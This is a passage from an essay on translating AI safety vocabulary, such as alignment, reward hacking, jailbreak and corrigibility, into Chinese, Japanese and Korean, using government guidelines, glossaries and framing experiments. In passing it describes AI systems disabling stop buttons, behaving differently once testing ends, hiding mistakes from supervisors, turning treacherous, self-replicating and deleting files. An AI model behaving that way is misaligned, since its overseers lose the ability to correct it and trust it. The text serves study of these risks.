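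Neither the footnote nor the Japan AI Safety Institute's slides on the evaluation guide explain the use of katakana. The slides list six elements of AI safety: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. In English, "safety" therefore refers to both the whole and one of its elements. Japanese writers can avoid this confusion by using セーフティ for the whole and 安全性 for the element. A chatbot that reveals a customer's address would fail on AIセーフティ, because that includes privacy, even if nobody was physically harmed.

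セーフティ in this sense also includes security. The institute has published a guide to red teaming under the heading AIセーフティ, and the guidelines describe a red team as one that checks an organisation's defences from an attacker's point of view.

The advantage may be accidental. Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, three months before Japan's opened, and sharing their name made the connection obvious. The footnote leaves the British institute's old and new names in English, so a Japanese reader can see that "Safety" became "Security".

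### Control and alignment in the guidelines

The guidelines treat control as part of safety. Under them, businesses should ensure 制御可能性 (seigyo kanōsei, "control possibility"), translated in the English version as "controllability". Engineers usually use the shorter 可制御性. The same sentence uses a loanword for control, コントロール (kontorōru), to explain that people should be able to control the AI as necessary, including by monitoring it. The aim is to prevent violations of people's rights, whether caused by how people use AI or by 意図しないAIの動作 (ito shinai AI no dōsa, "unintended AI behaviour"). Unlike the act, the guidelines therefore treat the system's own behaviour as a possible cause of harm.

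"Uncontrollable" has a more mechanical meaning. Under the guidelines, developers should look for ways to minimise risks such as 連動するロボットの制御不能 (rendō suru robotto no seigyo funō, "linked robots becoming impossible to control"), for example by using guardrail technology. The phrase suits a factory arm that keeps swinging after somebody presses stop, but it poorly describes a model that covertly disables the stop button.

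The passage closest to the fears of alignment researchers comes from an international code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. In it, they ask developers of the most advanced systems to pay attention to the risk of models copying themselves, or "self-replication" (自己複製, jiko fukusei), and of models training other models. Version 1.2 reproduces this passage in the main text but appears to weaken the instruction attached to the code. The marked-up Japanese shows a change from saying that developers "should comply" (遵守すべき, junshu subeki) with the code to saying that consulting it is "desirable" (望ましい, nozomashii).

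None of this covers corrigibility. The security principle presents changing or stopping an AI system as harms to guard against, which makes sense because it refers to unauthorised people. But the guidelines have no matching principle that a system should accept changes from authorised people, so a company could meet the security principle with a system that resisted being changed or stopped by anyone.

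The word "alignment" appears twice in the main Japanese text, both times in katakana. The definition of an AI developer includes maintaining and improving models through further training, partly for 調整（アライメント） (chōsei (araimento), "adjustment (alignment)"), so that the system acts in line with human intentions and values. This covers both intentions and values, like the definition in the Peking University survey. 調整 is an everyday word that people also use for adjusting the height of a chair or finding a date when everyone can meet.

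The Japanese footnote describes alignment as controlling (制御する, seigyo suru) a model's responses. The provisional English translation uses "control (alignment)" and applies it to how the model "behaves", which could include deleting files as well as answering questions. Only the English footnote gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of this later training.

In both places, alignment means a procedure that a developer carries out. The guidelines' eleven-term glossary does not define alignment, and the guidelines have no word for a model that remains *misaligned* after the procedure. A developer could truthfully report having done アライメント on a chatbot that still praised every user's business plan regardless of its quality.

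The ministries' definition of an AI agent in the glossary also doesn't specify whose goals the agent pursues. They define an agent as a system that acts autonomously to achieve 特定の目標 (tokutei no mokuhyō, "a specific goal"). They then quote, for reference, an international standard in which the agent acts to achieve 自らの目標 (mizukara no mokuhyō, "its own goals").

For "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, the Japanese refers to 設定された目的 (settei sareta mokuteki, "set objectives") without specifying who set them. The translators rendered this as "objectives given by humans". They also added that the system acts "without human intervention", a phrase with no counterpart in the Japanese.

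### Korea's foundation of trust

Korea's AI law includes the word "trust" (신뢰, silloe) in its title, 인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법 (ingongjineung baljeon-gwa silloe giban joseong deung-e gwanhan gibonbeop, "basic act on AI development, the building of a foundation of trust, and related matters"). The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, according to a Korean guideline for high-impact AI businesses, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

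The Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025) translates the Korean law's title as the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Trustworthy Platform. The translation omits 발전 (baljeon, "development") and renders 기반 (giban, "foundation") as "platform", which sounds like software. It also uses "trustworthy" to describe the platform, whereas 신뢰 (silloe, "trust") in the Korean title is something the law is meant to build in society.

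The act's title pairs two aims that can support each other, since people are more likely to adopt a technology they trust. The portal describes the act's purposes similarly, as protecting people's rights and dignity, improving their quality of life and making the country more competitive. Japan's official summary makes much the same connection in terms of problems, listing public unease next to the complaint that Japan is falling behind in AI.

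Trust is different from safety, though. Patients may trust a symptom checker that is often wrong. As passed, the Korean act partly combines the two ideas. It describes AI safety, 인공지능안전 (ingongjineung anjeon), as a state that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI-related risks and also maintains the foundation of trust in a society that uses AI. A scandal that frightened the public without injuring anyone could therefore count against safety.

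The act also requires operators to secure 안전성 (anjeonseong, "safety") for systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and be ready to monitor and respond to 안전사고 (anjeon sago, "safety accidents"). Koreans normally use the latter term for accidents on building sites or school trips, often ones that more care could have prevented. It fits a warehouse robot that hits a worker because nobody tested its brakes, but fits less well when a model passes every test and later behaves differently because it detects that testing has ended.

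A separate group of duties applies to 고영향 인공지능 (goyeonghyang ingongjineung, "high-impact AI"). The guideline's chapter on these duties asks operators to:

- set up and run a risk management plan;
- explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as this is technically possible;
- protect users;
- provide for human management and supervision;
- keep documents showing what they have done to secure 안전성·신뢰성 (anjeonseong, silloeseong).

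The last word in that list, 신뢰성, can mean either "reliability" or "trustworthiness". Japan's guidelines use the word with the same Chinese roots, 信頼性 (shinraisei), to mean that a system does what its requirements specify, and translate it as "reliability". A Korean engineer who read 신뢰성 as "reliability" might document how often a system breaks down, while one who read it as "trustworthiness" might also include evidence that the system treats people fairly. The Korean guideline's model form is called 안전신뢰문서 (anjeon silloe munseo, "safety-trust document"), which drops the suffix 성 and so is closer to "trust".

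For human oversight, the guideline uses 관리·감독 (gwalli, gamdok, "management and supervision"), a phrase that also describes how managers oversee staff and regulators oversee banks. It differs from 제어, the word for operating a machine, and 통제, the word for exercising authority. Like "controllability" in Japan's guidelines, it describes a job for people. An operator could appoint a well-qualified supervisor even if the system had learned to hide its mistakes from supervisors.

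### Whose failure it is

The Korean guideline includes a worked example for recruitment, and the appendix to Japan's guidelines describes a company that uses an AI model to help judge job applications. The model is trained on past applications and recruiters' decisions on them. The appendix classes the recruitment department as the "AI business user" and the applicant as a 業務外利用者 (gyōmugai riyōsha, "non-business user"). The applicant may never use the system, but the term also includes people who benefit or suffer from an AI service without using it.

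Suppose such a model rejects everyone who has taken time off to raise children, because past recruiters usually did. Under Japan's guidelines, this is unfairness to applicants caused by biased data. Under the Korean guideline, it is probably a sign of weak risk management or supervision. Both descriptions are accurate and could lead to useful fixes. But an alignment researcher would add that the developer trained the model to predict whom recruiters had chosen, when the company wanted to know who would do the job well. Neither set of headings has an obvious place for choosing the wrong proxy.

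Japan's appendix goes further than the main guidelines in sorting risks by cause. Under attacks on AI systems, it includes a 悪意のある第三者 (akui no aru daisansha, "malicious third party") who gets a model to produce output that ignores the controls set on it. The passage uses the verb 悪用する (akuyō suru, "put to bad use") for what attackers do. The main text uses the same word for misuse in general, also by people. In the Korean abstract of the Fudan survey on reward hacking, the related verb 악용하다 instead describes what the model does to its reward.

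The appendix covers misbehaving agents under a different heading, erroneous output caused by hallucinations and the like. It warns that an agent acting autonomously may order goods or delete files when nobody intended it to, so the photographer's lost pictures would fall under this heading. This classification makes the deletion look like a wrong answer. But checking facts against a reliable source, a common remedy for hallucinations, would not help if the agent had identified the files correctly and deleted them because that freed the most space.

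A footnote to the same entry warns that as agents become more autonomous, they may interact too quickly for human monitoring alone to keep up, and suggests that AI systems might monitor one another. This is an unusually direct admission that human supervision may not be enough, but the footnote does not discuss what would happen if the monitoring systems shared the same faults.

The language of defective products is less prominent. Japan's guidelines ask developers and providers to pass on the causes of any 不具合 (fuguai, "something not working properly"), an everyday word that an office worker might use for a problem with a photocopier. Japan's product liability law uses the more serious word 欠陥 (kekkan, "defect") for a fault that can make a manufacturer liable for damages. A reader of the guidelines would expect a developer to respond to a 不具合 with an update before anyone sued over it.

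Japan's act therefore focuses on misuse, while the Japanese guidelines start from harm to people and include attacks, faults and unintended behaviour among the possible causes. The Korean guideline starts from the duties of the business. Even if a business has a plan, a supervisor and a file of documents, it may be hard to tell from the guideline's headings whether the system was pursuing the right goals.

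### Why a word is missing

A missing word may mean that a language has no accepted term for an idea, or that the drafters did not address it. They may also have described the idea in other words. The Japanese guidelines and the risk list in their appendix contain all these cases:

| Idea | Word available in Japanese | Treatment in the official guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | アライメント | Present, as a kind of adjustment during training |
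| Jailbreak | 脱獄 or ジェイルブレイク | Described as getting round safeguards or ignoring a model's controls |
| Reward hacking | 報酬ハッキング | Not addressed as such, though "unintended behaviour" could cover the results |
| Loss of control | 制御喪失 or 制御不能 | Addressed for linked robots, with self-replication as a separate risk |
| Corrigibility | No clearly established word | Not addressed |

Japanese has two words for jailbreaking, but the main guidelines use neither. They still cover it through the G7 code, which includes a request that developers share information about attempts to get around safeguards. The drafters may have wanted to avoid slang or may have followed the code's wording.

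The guidelines name reinforcement learning as a training method but never discuss reward hacking, so the problem is not one of translation. The closest word to "reward" in the main text is 報奨金 (hōshōkin, "bounty"), meaning money that a company might pay to people who report weaknesses in its system.

It is harder to tell why the guidelines leave out corrigibility, because Japanese may have no accepted word for it and the guidelines also do not discuss the idea. But officials who could describe a jailbreak without naming it could also have written, in one ordinary sentence, that a system should not resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. The lack of a technical term is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the omission.

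The Korean guideline's headings don't mention alignment (정렬), jailbreaking (탈옥) or reward hacking (보상 해킹), even though Korean has all three terms. Headings that list a company's duties are unlikely to name particular failures. An operator's risk management plan could cover all of them or none.

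## Who chooses the translations

No single authority decides how to say "reward hacking" or "corrigibility" in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Whoever translates a text first has to pick a word, and later writers may copy it, replace it or never come across it. Book translators, journalists, standards committees and translation programs have all produced translations of such terms.

### One translator and one book

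The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines far more capable than people, made many alignment terms familiar in English. Translating the book into Japanese required words for dozens of them at once, and the web page *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* lists 29 of the Japanese terms chosen.

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" describes an AI system that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. The Japanese edition uses 面従腹背 (menjū fukuhai, "face obeys, belly turns its back"), an existing idiom for obeying a superior outwardly while defying them inwardly. The idiom suits a clerk who agrees to a new filing system in a meeting and then keeps using the old one.

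A Japanese reader understands the idiom at once, including its worrying suggestion that good behaviour may be insincere. But the idiom doesn't imply that the clerk will eventually strike, as Bostrom's system does. The clerk could go on like this until retirement. The idiom also hints at resentment, which Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on, because cooperating is the best strategy for a weak system whatever it wants.

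The idiom is also hard to search for. The compiler hoped the list would help people find Japanese discussions of AI safety, because searching for the book's title mostly turns up shops selling the book. But according to a note beside 面従腹背, results for that term won't be about AI safety. They are more likely to be about office politics or a 2018 book with that title by a former vice-minister of education.

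For "mindcrime", the translator copied the sound, マインド・クライム (maindo kuraimu). Bostrom uses the term for harm that a computer does to conscious minds inside its own simulations, for instance by creating thousands of simulated people for an experiment and then deleting them. The copied sound conveys none of this, and katakana doesn't distinguish "crime" from "climb", so クライム also appears in the Japanese term for a cycling hill climb. But a translation by meaning risked coming close to 思想犯 (shisōhan, "thought criminal"), a label for political offenders in pre-war Japan.

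A transliteration should be easier to search for than an idiom, since few people have any other reason to write it. マインド・クライム is an exception because the American rock band Queensrÿche released an album called *Operation: Mindcrime* in 1988. The book's オラクル (orakuru) for "oracle", a system that only answers questions, is even harder to search for because it is also the Japanese name of the software company Oracle.

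The book's nearest equivalent to reward hacking is "perverse instantiation", in which a system fulfils the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate. Told to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into grins. The Japanese translation, 偏屈なインスタンシエイション (henkutsu na insutanshieishon, "cranky instantiation"), combines a word for a stubborn, eccentric person with a phonetic copy of "instantiation" that few readers would recognise. The first word suggests that the machine has a difficult personality, although the fault is in the goal it was given. A search for 報酬ハッキング, the usual Japanese for reward hacking, would not find this term.

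Some of the other choices look like mistakes. "Infrastructure profusion", in which a system turns everything within reach into equipment for its goal, became インフラの灌流と浪費 (infura no kanryū to rōhi, "perfusion and waste of infrastructure"). 灌流 is the medical word for pumping fluid through an organ, so somebody may have misread "profusion" as "perfusion". "Failure mode" became 不具合モード (fuguai mōdo, "malfunction mode"), though engineers already had the term 故障モード (koshō mōdo, "breakdown mode"). 不具合 is the mild word that Japan's business guidelines use for everyday faults, so it understates Bostrom's failure modes, which include human extinction.

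A translator can keep terms consistent within a book, but other writers are free to choose different ones. The book translates "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly) as 整合性のある外挿的意志 (seigōsei no aru gaisōteki ishi, "extrapolated will with consistency"). The compiler notes that Japanese Wikipedia uses 一貫推定意志 (ikkan suitei ishi, "consistent estimated will"). A reader who knows only one of these terms could easily miss a discussion that uses the other.

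### From a newsroom to a dataset

The Chinese technology news site Jiqizhixin (机器之心, jīqì zhī xīn, "heart of the machine") began keeping a word list because its staff translated foreign papers and blog posts. When Jiqizhixin (2017) opened the list to the public, it said that some AI terms had no standard Chinese translation and invited corrections.

The staff had translated "differentiable boundary tree", a machine learning method, as 可微分界树 (kěwēi fēnjiè shù). Both 可微 and 可微分 can mean "differentiable", so it isn't obvious whether the character 分 belongs to that word or to the next one, 分界 ("boundary"). A reader objected that the phrase was hard to understand without the English beside it and proposed 可微分边界树 (kěwēifēn biānjiè shù), which uses a different word for "boundary" and is much easier to divide into words.

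The list has since grown to about 2,442 terms, according to Jiqizhixin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Terminology-Database*. The first two editions mostly recorded words from the site's own translation work. Since the third edition, the editors have also drawn on textbooks and specialists. Jiqizhixin's *Letter A* includes 智能体 (zhìnéngtǐ, "intelligent body") for "agent" and 对抗样本 (duìkàng yàngběn, "adversarial sample") for "adversarial example", but has no entry for "alignment".

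Liu, Ouzzani and colleagues (2024) drew on the newsroom's glossary for a much larger project, GIST, which they describe in *Towards Global AI Inclusivity*. GIST is a dataset of about 5,000 English AI terms with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian, but not Korean. The researchers used a language model to pick out terms from 879 award-winning papers published at 18 leading conferences from 2000 to 2023. They dropped any term that appeared in only one paper, had three experts check the rest, and added terms from existing glossaries, including Jiqizhixin's. The Chinese part has 6,426 terms and the Japanese part 4,770.

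Liu and colleagues first tried machine translation. They gave the terms to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google Translate, and counted how often the answers matched exactly. All three agreed on 42.7% of the Chinese terms but only 16.6% of the Japanese ones. All three gave different answers for about a fifth of the Chinese terms and 43% of the Japanese ones. The systems were already old when the dataset came out, and two different answers can both be correct, but the translation a reader got could still depend a lot on which program they used.

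Japanese translators must also choose whether to translate a term or copy its sound, which may explain part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues asked another language model which terms specialists normally translate, its answers selected 95.0% of terms for Chinese and 53.8% for Japanese. These figures come from one model's answers, not a count of real texts, but they fit the reasons Chinese translators tend to translate a term's meaning.

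Liu and colleagues then recruited people online who described themselves as AI specialists fluent in both languages, and collected ten translations of each term. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, chose the final translation from these ten and Google's version. Its choice was used even when most of the recruits had agreed on a different translation.

To test this arrangement, a separate group compared GPT-4o's choices with the results of a majority vote, on a sample of terms where the two differed:

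| | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations good | 50.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o's choice better | 28.8% | 24.4% |
| Majority's choice better | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| Both bad | 2.7% | 2.6% |

GPT-4o did better, but more than half the time the judges thought either word would do. In such cases the choice makes little difference to quality, but a glossary that records only one word still favours it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GIST assumes one translation for each English term, so it can't show that Chinese writers use both 奖励破解 ("reward cracking") and 奖励黑客 ("reward hacker"). Jiqizhixin's list sometimes gives two renderings, separated by a slash.

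Judges also compared GIST with an earlier list of about 250 terms. They preferred GIST's Chinese translation in 43.0% of comparisons and the older list's in 16.0%. For Japanese, the figures were 31.5% and 7.0%, and the judges rated both translations good in most of the remaining comparisons.

A glossary has more influence when software applies it. Liu and colleagues had a language model revise machine translations using GIST's terms, and built a demonstration website that does this for research papers. The revised translations usually scored higher on similarity to a reference translation. But GPT-4o had put GIST's terms into the references too, so any translation that used the same words had an advantage. Specialists who checked samples of those references judged the terminology accurate in 91% of the Chinese ones and 72% of the Japanese ones.

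Alignment terms are not prominent in GIST. The 150 most frequent terms in the award-winning papers include "reward function", "policy" and "token", but not "alignment", "reward hacking", "jailbreak" or "corrigibility", though some of these may appear further down the list. The method also tends to leave out new terms, because a term must appear in at least two award-winning papers to qualify, and translators have usually needed it long before then.

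Glossaries from Chinese into English serve a different reader. Ben Murphy, who leads translation at CSET, maintains the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* with the Emerging Technology Observatory. The glossary translates AI对齐 (AI duìqí) as "AI alignment", with no alternatives or note. Murphy last changed the entry on 7 July 2022, so AI对齐 was already in use when Xiong's survey argued for it over 对齐 alone more than a year later.

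Not every glossary aims to fix a translation, as the paired ones from Brookings and Tsinghua CISS show.

### Standards and official names

The Chinese government can settle on a term quickly when it wants one. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, used 词元 (cíyuán, "word-unit") for *token* at a forum in Beijing in March 2026. Li and Wu cite the text of the speech, dated 23 March, two days before the national terminology committee announced the word. The committee may have already chosen it by then.

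Officials had a practical reason to care what tokens were called. Liu Liehong described the token as a "settlement unit" linking technology suppliers with commercial demand, as the reporter 刘 noted, and anything that companies bill for needs a name. Companies do not bill for corrigibility, so there is less pressure to name it. By May, People's Daily (2026) was reporting that China's daily use of 词元 had passed 140 trillion in March. The newspaper still added "Token" in brackets and explained that a 词元 can be a single character, a punctuation mark or part of a phrase, although 词 means "word".

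China also has a national standard for AI terminology, GB/T 41867-2022. The government issued it on 12 October 2022, and it took effect on 1 May 2023. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory. The standard was issued before ChatGPT was released, so it is unlikely to include a settled word for jailbreaking a chatbot.

A standard's definition can also be quoted where it doesn't fit. In an entry on swarm intelligence in a glossary of military AI, Tsinghua CISS quotes the standard's definition of 人工智能集群 (réngōng zhìnéng jíqún, "AI cluster"), a set of computing units under unified control. According to the standard's notes, these units are things like servers and accelerator chips. The entry then defines swarm intelligence as something that arises among many simple individuals, which is nearly the opposite arrangement. 集群 can mean a cluster of servers or a swarm of drones, but the official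 definition covers only the servers.

Japan's standard for AI terminology, JIS X 22989, reproduces ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) without technical changes, so the people who prepared it could choose the Japanese words but not which ideas to define. The Information Processing Society of Japan wrote the draft, and a committee that included people from Hitachi, Fujitsu and a consumer advisers' association reviewed it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry established the standard in August 2023.

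The Japanese standard translates "trustworthiness" as トラストワージネス (torasutowājinesu), a long and awkward transliteration, but it leaves 信頼性 (shinraisei) free to mean "reliability", a separate property in the same list. The list also distinguishes 安全 (anzen, "safety") from セキュリティ (sekyuriti, "security"). Korea adopted the same international standard in December 2023, but the title of a companion standard translates "trustworthiness" as 신뢰성 (silloeseong), which can also mean "reliability".

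The Japanese standard arranges its terms in seven groups, including data, neural networks and trustworthiness, and none of the headings mentions alignment. Its introduction says that words such as 理解 (rikai, "understanding") and 意思決定 (ishi kettei, "decision-making") are not meant to personify AI systems. That disclaimer would be hard to apply to 面従腹背 (menjū fukuhai, "obeying outwardly while opposing inwardly"), because the term attributes hidden hostility to a system.

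In Korea, published usage is a better guide to how "alignment" is translated than a standard. In *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Ethics Based Alignment Technology*, an article from a state-funded research institute, Kim, Lee and colleagues use 정렬 (jeongnyeol, "orderly rows") for "alignment" in the Korean title. One article doesn't make a standard, but students and journalists who read it will probably copy the word.

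Google tells users of its glossary that machine learning terminology "will probably never be completely standardized". Zhao proposes using 安保 for "security", but the translation will become standard only if other writers adopt it.

### One passage through translation software

Unsloth's *RL Reward Hacking*, the English original of the Chinese and Japanese manual pages described earlier, refers to an algorithm that "learns a trick or exploits something to increase the reward". The two translations treat that short passage and the text around it quite differently:

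| English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| "Reward Hacking" in the page title | 奖励黑客 (jiǎnglì hēikè, "reward hacker") | 報酬ハッキング (hōshū hakkingu, "reward hacking") |
| "Reward Hacking" in the text | 回报操纵 (huíbào cāozòng, "return manipulation") | 報酬ハッキング |
| "a trick" | 某个技巧 (mǒu ge jìqiǎo, "a certain technique") | 手口 (teguchi, "an offender's method") |
| "exploits something" | 利用某些手段 (lìyòng mǒuxiē shǒuduàn, "uses certain means") | 抜け穴 (nukeana, "loophole") |
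| "Cheating" as a heading | 作弊 (zuòbì, "cheating") | 不正 (fusei, "wrongdoing") |

The Chinese translation renders "trick" as a technique, which could be a compliment, while the Japanese renders it as a criminal's method. The English word allows either reading. The Japanese also translates "something" as a loophole, which makes it more specific than the original about what went wrong. Its word for "cheating", 不正, is stronger than the English, and Japan's AI act uses it for "wrongful" purposes.

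The Chinese page uses two terms for "reward hacking" without explaining that they mean the same thing. The English is consistent, so the inconsistency came from the translation. The software may have translated the title separately, without seeing the definition.

The combative tone comes from the English, since the Chinese 对抗 (duìkàng, "fight against") and the Japanese 対抗 (taikō, "oppose") both translate "counter".

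Both pages also contain an error that a programmer would be unlikely to make. The English advises restricting `locals` and `globals`, which are names in the Python programming language. Unsloth's Chinese page translates them as 局部变量 (júbù biànliàng, "local variables") and 全局变量 (quánjú biànliàng, "global variables"), still formatted as code, and its Japanese page does the same. The translated words would not work in a program in place of the Python names. The mistake suggests that software translated the pages and nobody checked them closely.

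Other automated pages are also inconsistent. Seofai's Japanese glossary translates "AI alignment" as AIアラインメント (AI arainmento), which copies the English sound, but "model alignment" as モデル整合性 (moderu seigōsei, "model consistency"). In the first entry, a complete Japanese sentence about a platform that uses AI technology replaces the phrase "AI technology" in the middle of an English sentence. Traeai's summary translates "agent" as the ambiguous 代理, while Jiqizhixin's glossary uses the clearer 智能体.

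A newcomer can't easily tell such a page from a careful one, and either may appear first in a search. If developers later train translation models on these pages, a translation chosen by accident could become common.

### Why most of the terms start in English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, drawn from the main family of conferences and workshops on language processing. It excluded the 28% that were not about language model safety and recorded the languages studied in the rest. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language.

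The gap in number between publications that studied only English and those that studied any other language has widened. In 2020, six studied only English and one studied another language. In 2024, the counts were 118 and 35. Work on alignment and on jailbreaking had the largest imbalances of any topic. Researchers who studied Chinese usually included it in a comparison of several languages and did not examine it in depth.

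Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied, while every paper on another language did. English-speaking authors can treat their language as the default, and the same habit affects vocabulary. Someone who coins "reward hacking" in English has no reason to ask how it will sound in Korean, and the Korean translator receives the term after its meaning has begun to settle.

The survey measures which languages researchers study, not which languages they write in or where they come from. It found papers by searching for "safe" and "safety" in abstracts at conferences that publish mainly in English, so it would miss articles in Chinese, Japanese or Korean journals, such as the Peking University survey. It therefore shows what a researcher in Beijing or Seoul will find in the international literature, but not how much alignment research exists in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

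That researcher has good reason to publish in English too. The Fudan University group published its survey of reward hacking in English, and a website provided the Chinese abstract. An idea developed in Shanghai can therefore be named in English and reach Chinese readers through someone else's translation.

Chinese policy terms can also end up with more than one English translation. TC260 translates 内生 (nèishēng, "inside-grown") as "inherent", but Jia and colleagues use "internal" in their abstract, so an English reader who searches for "inherent" will miss it.

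## Whether the choice of word changes how a failure is understood

People who worry about renderings such as 奖励黑客 (jiǎnglì hēikè, "reward hacker") usually fear that the word suggests a break-in and leads readers to look for an intruder. Those readers would then choose remedies that suit a break-in, such as tighter security, and leave the badly chosen reward unchanged.

Each step from the word to a reader's recommendation needs its own evidence. Older uses of 黑客 show that it can suggest an intruder, but only evidence from readers can show whether they think of one. A reader who does might still recommend rewriting the reward. No published experiment appears to have tested all the steps for an AI term in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who changed a few words in a short text and asked people what they thought. A framing effect occurs when people judge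 the same facts differently because the wording has changed.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes an experiment in which 485 students at two Californian universities read a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that called it a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then said what Addison should do. In the beast group, 74% of answers favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% in the virus group. The other answers favoured dealing with causes such as poverty and poor education.

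The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The researchers therefore knew what each word suggested before they tested whether readers applied the suggestion to crime. Nobody seems to have done this for 黑客 or its Korean counterpart 해킹 (haeking, "hacking").

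In a second experiment, people read that crime was either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city, with no other difference in wording. Among 253 people, 71% of answers in the beast group favoured enforcement, compared with 54% in the virus group. Some people had written only that Addison needed more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. After the researchers sorted these answers by what each person thought police officers were for, the figures were 59% and 37%.

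The word had an effect only when it described the crime. In another experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a description of crime in Addison that used neither metaphor. Enforcement made up 64% of answers in one group and 65% in the other.

When people had to choose one aspect of Addison to look into, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. This is the most worrying result for incident investigation, because investigators who start by looking for an intruder may never examine the reward. But the difference disappeared when the researchers moved the metaphor from the first sentence to the last. They concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what follows, including ambiguous phrases such as "defense systems", which could refer to a city wall or an immune system.

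"Reward hacking" often appears in a title or opening sentence, where a metaphor had the most effect in the experiments. However, the Addison paragraph never explained why crime was rising, so readers could infer a cause from the metaphor. A technical paper normally explains within a sentence or two that the model exploited a flaw in its reward. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how readers understand a short news item about 보상 해킹 (bosang haeking, "reward hacking") than a research survey.

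### The failed replication and the reply

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) asked people to choose from a list of measures and again found that the beast and virus groups chose differently. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up this version with four experiments and found no framing effect.

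The researchers added a version that simply called crime a "problem" and another that left out later phrases, such as "defense systems", that could keep the opening metaphor going. In two of the experiments, people also ranked the measures before reading, so the researchers could see whether anyone's opinion changed. One of these experiments was in Dutch and used Almere, a real city in the Netherlands.

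Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2, according to how many of their two favourite measures involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was called a problem. Reading about crime changed opinions whichever word people saw, and in one experiment the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

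The three smaller experiments had about 250 people each. Steen and colleagues calculated that each experiment had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. They ran the largest experiment because detecting a small effect would require at least 967 people.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on one of the five measures, which combined neighbourhood watch schemes with community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014.

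Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen and colleagues' largest sample with 526 new participants and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. On that count, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement first, against 29.6% of the virus group. With the old coding, the same data showed the virus making people *more* inclined towards enforcement. The direction of the effect therefore depended on how the researchers classified one answer.

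The new ratings give a reason for the change, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky made it after Steen and colleagues had reported no effect. Their follow-up experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed measure and offered only police patrols or education reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. This gap of 7.6 percentage points was less than half the gap in the original one-word experiment.

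In Germany, Christmann and Göhring repeated the original study in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* and also found an effect. A single word can probably change which remedy some people prefer, but the change may be small, and the way researchers count the answers can easily hide or create it.

### Blame for what an AI system does

The Addison experiments measured remedies and choices of what to investigate, but not blame. Other researchers have studied blame, including for harm involving AI, without asking what should happen next.

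Grammar can affect blame even without a metaphor. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read about a restaurant fire. Some read that Mrs Smith "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled" as she reached for a napkin. The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

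Petersen and Almor applied the same idea to an imaginary chatbot, Dr. A.I., whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version of the story presents Dr. A.I. as an agent that "made an error when it recommended" a home cure, while the other presents it as a tool that its company created. The researchers asked 122 students to rate responsibility from 1 to 100.

The average blame ratings hardly differed. Students gave the AI 49.9 when it was the actor and 49.1 when it was a tool, and gave the company 72.1 and 69.3, respectively. Because ratings clustered at points such as 0, 50 and 100, Petersen and Almor relied on a statistical model that also included students' experience with AI. According to this model, when the AI was the actor, students with little experience blamed it more, and students in general blamed the company less.

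The finding about the company is the weaker one, since the raw averages differ slightly in the opposite direction. The stories also differed in more than grammar. The chatbot relied on "the company's data" in the tool version and on "what it knew" in the other. Mentioning the company's data gives readers an extra reason to blame the company.

A larger experiment found little effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States whose main language was English. Most read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in wording that either made the systems sound human or did not. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

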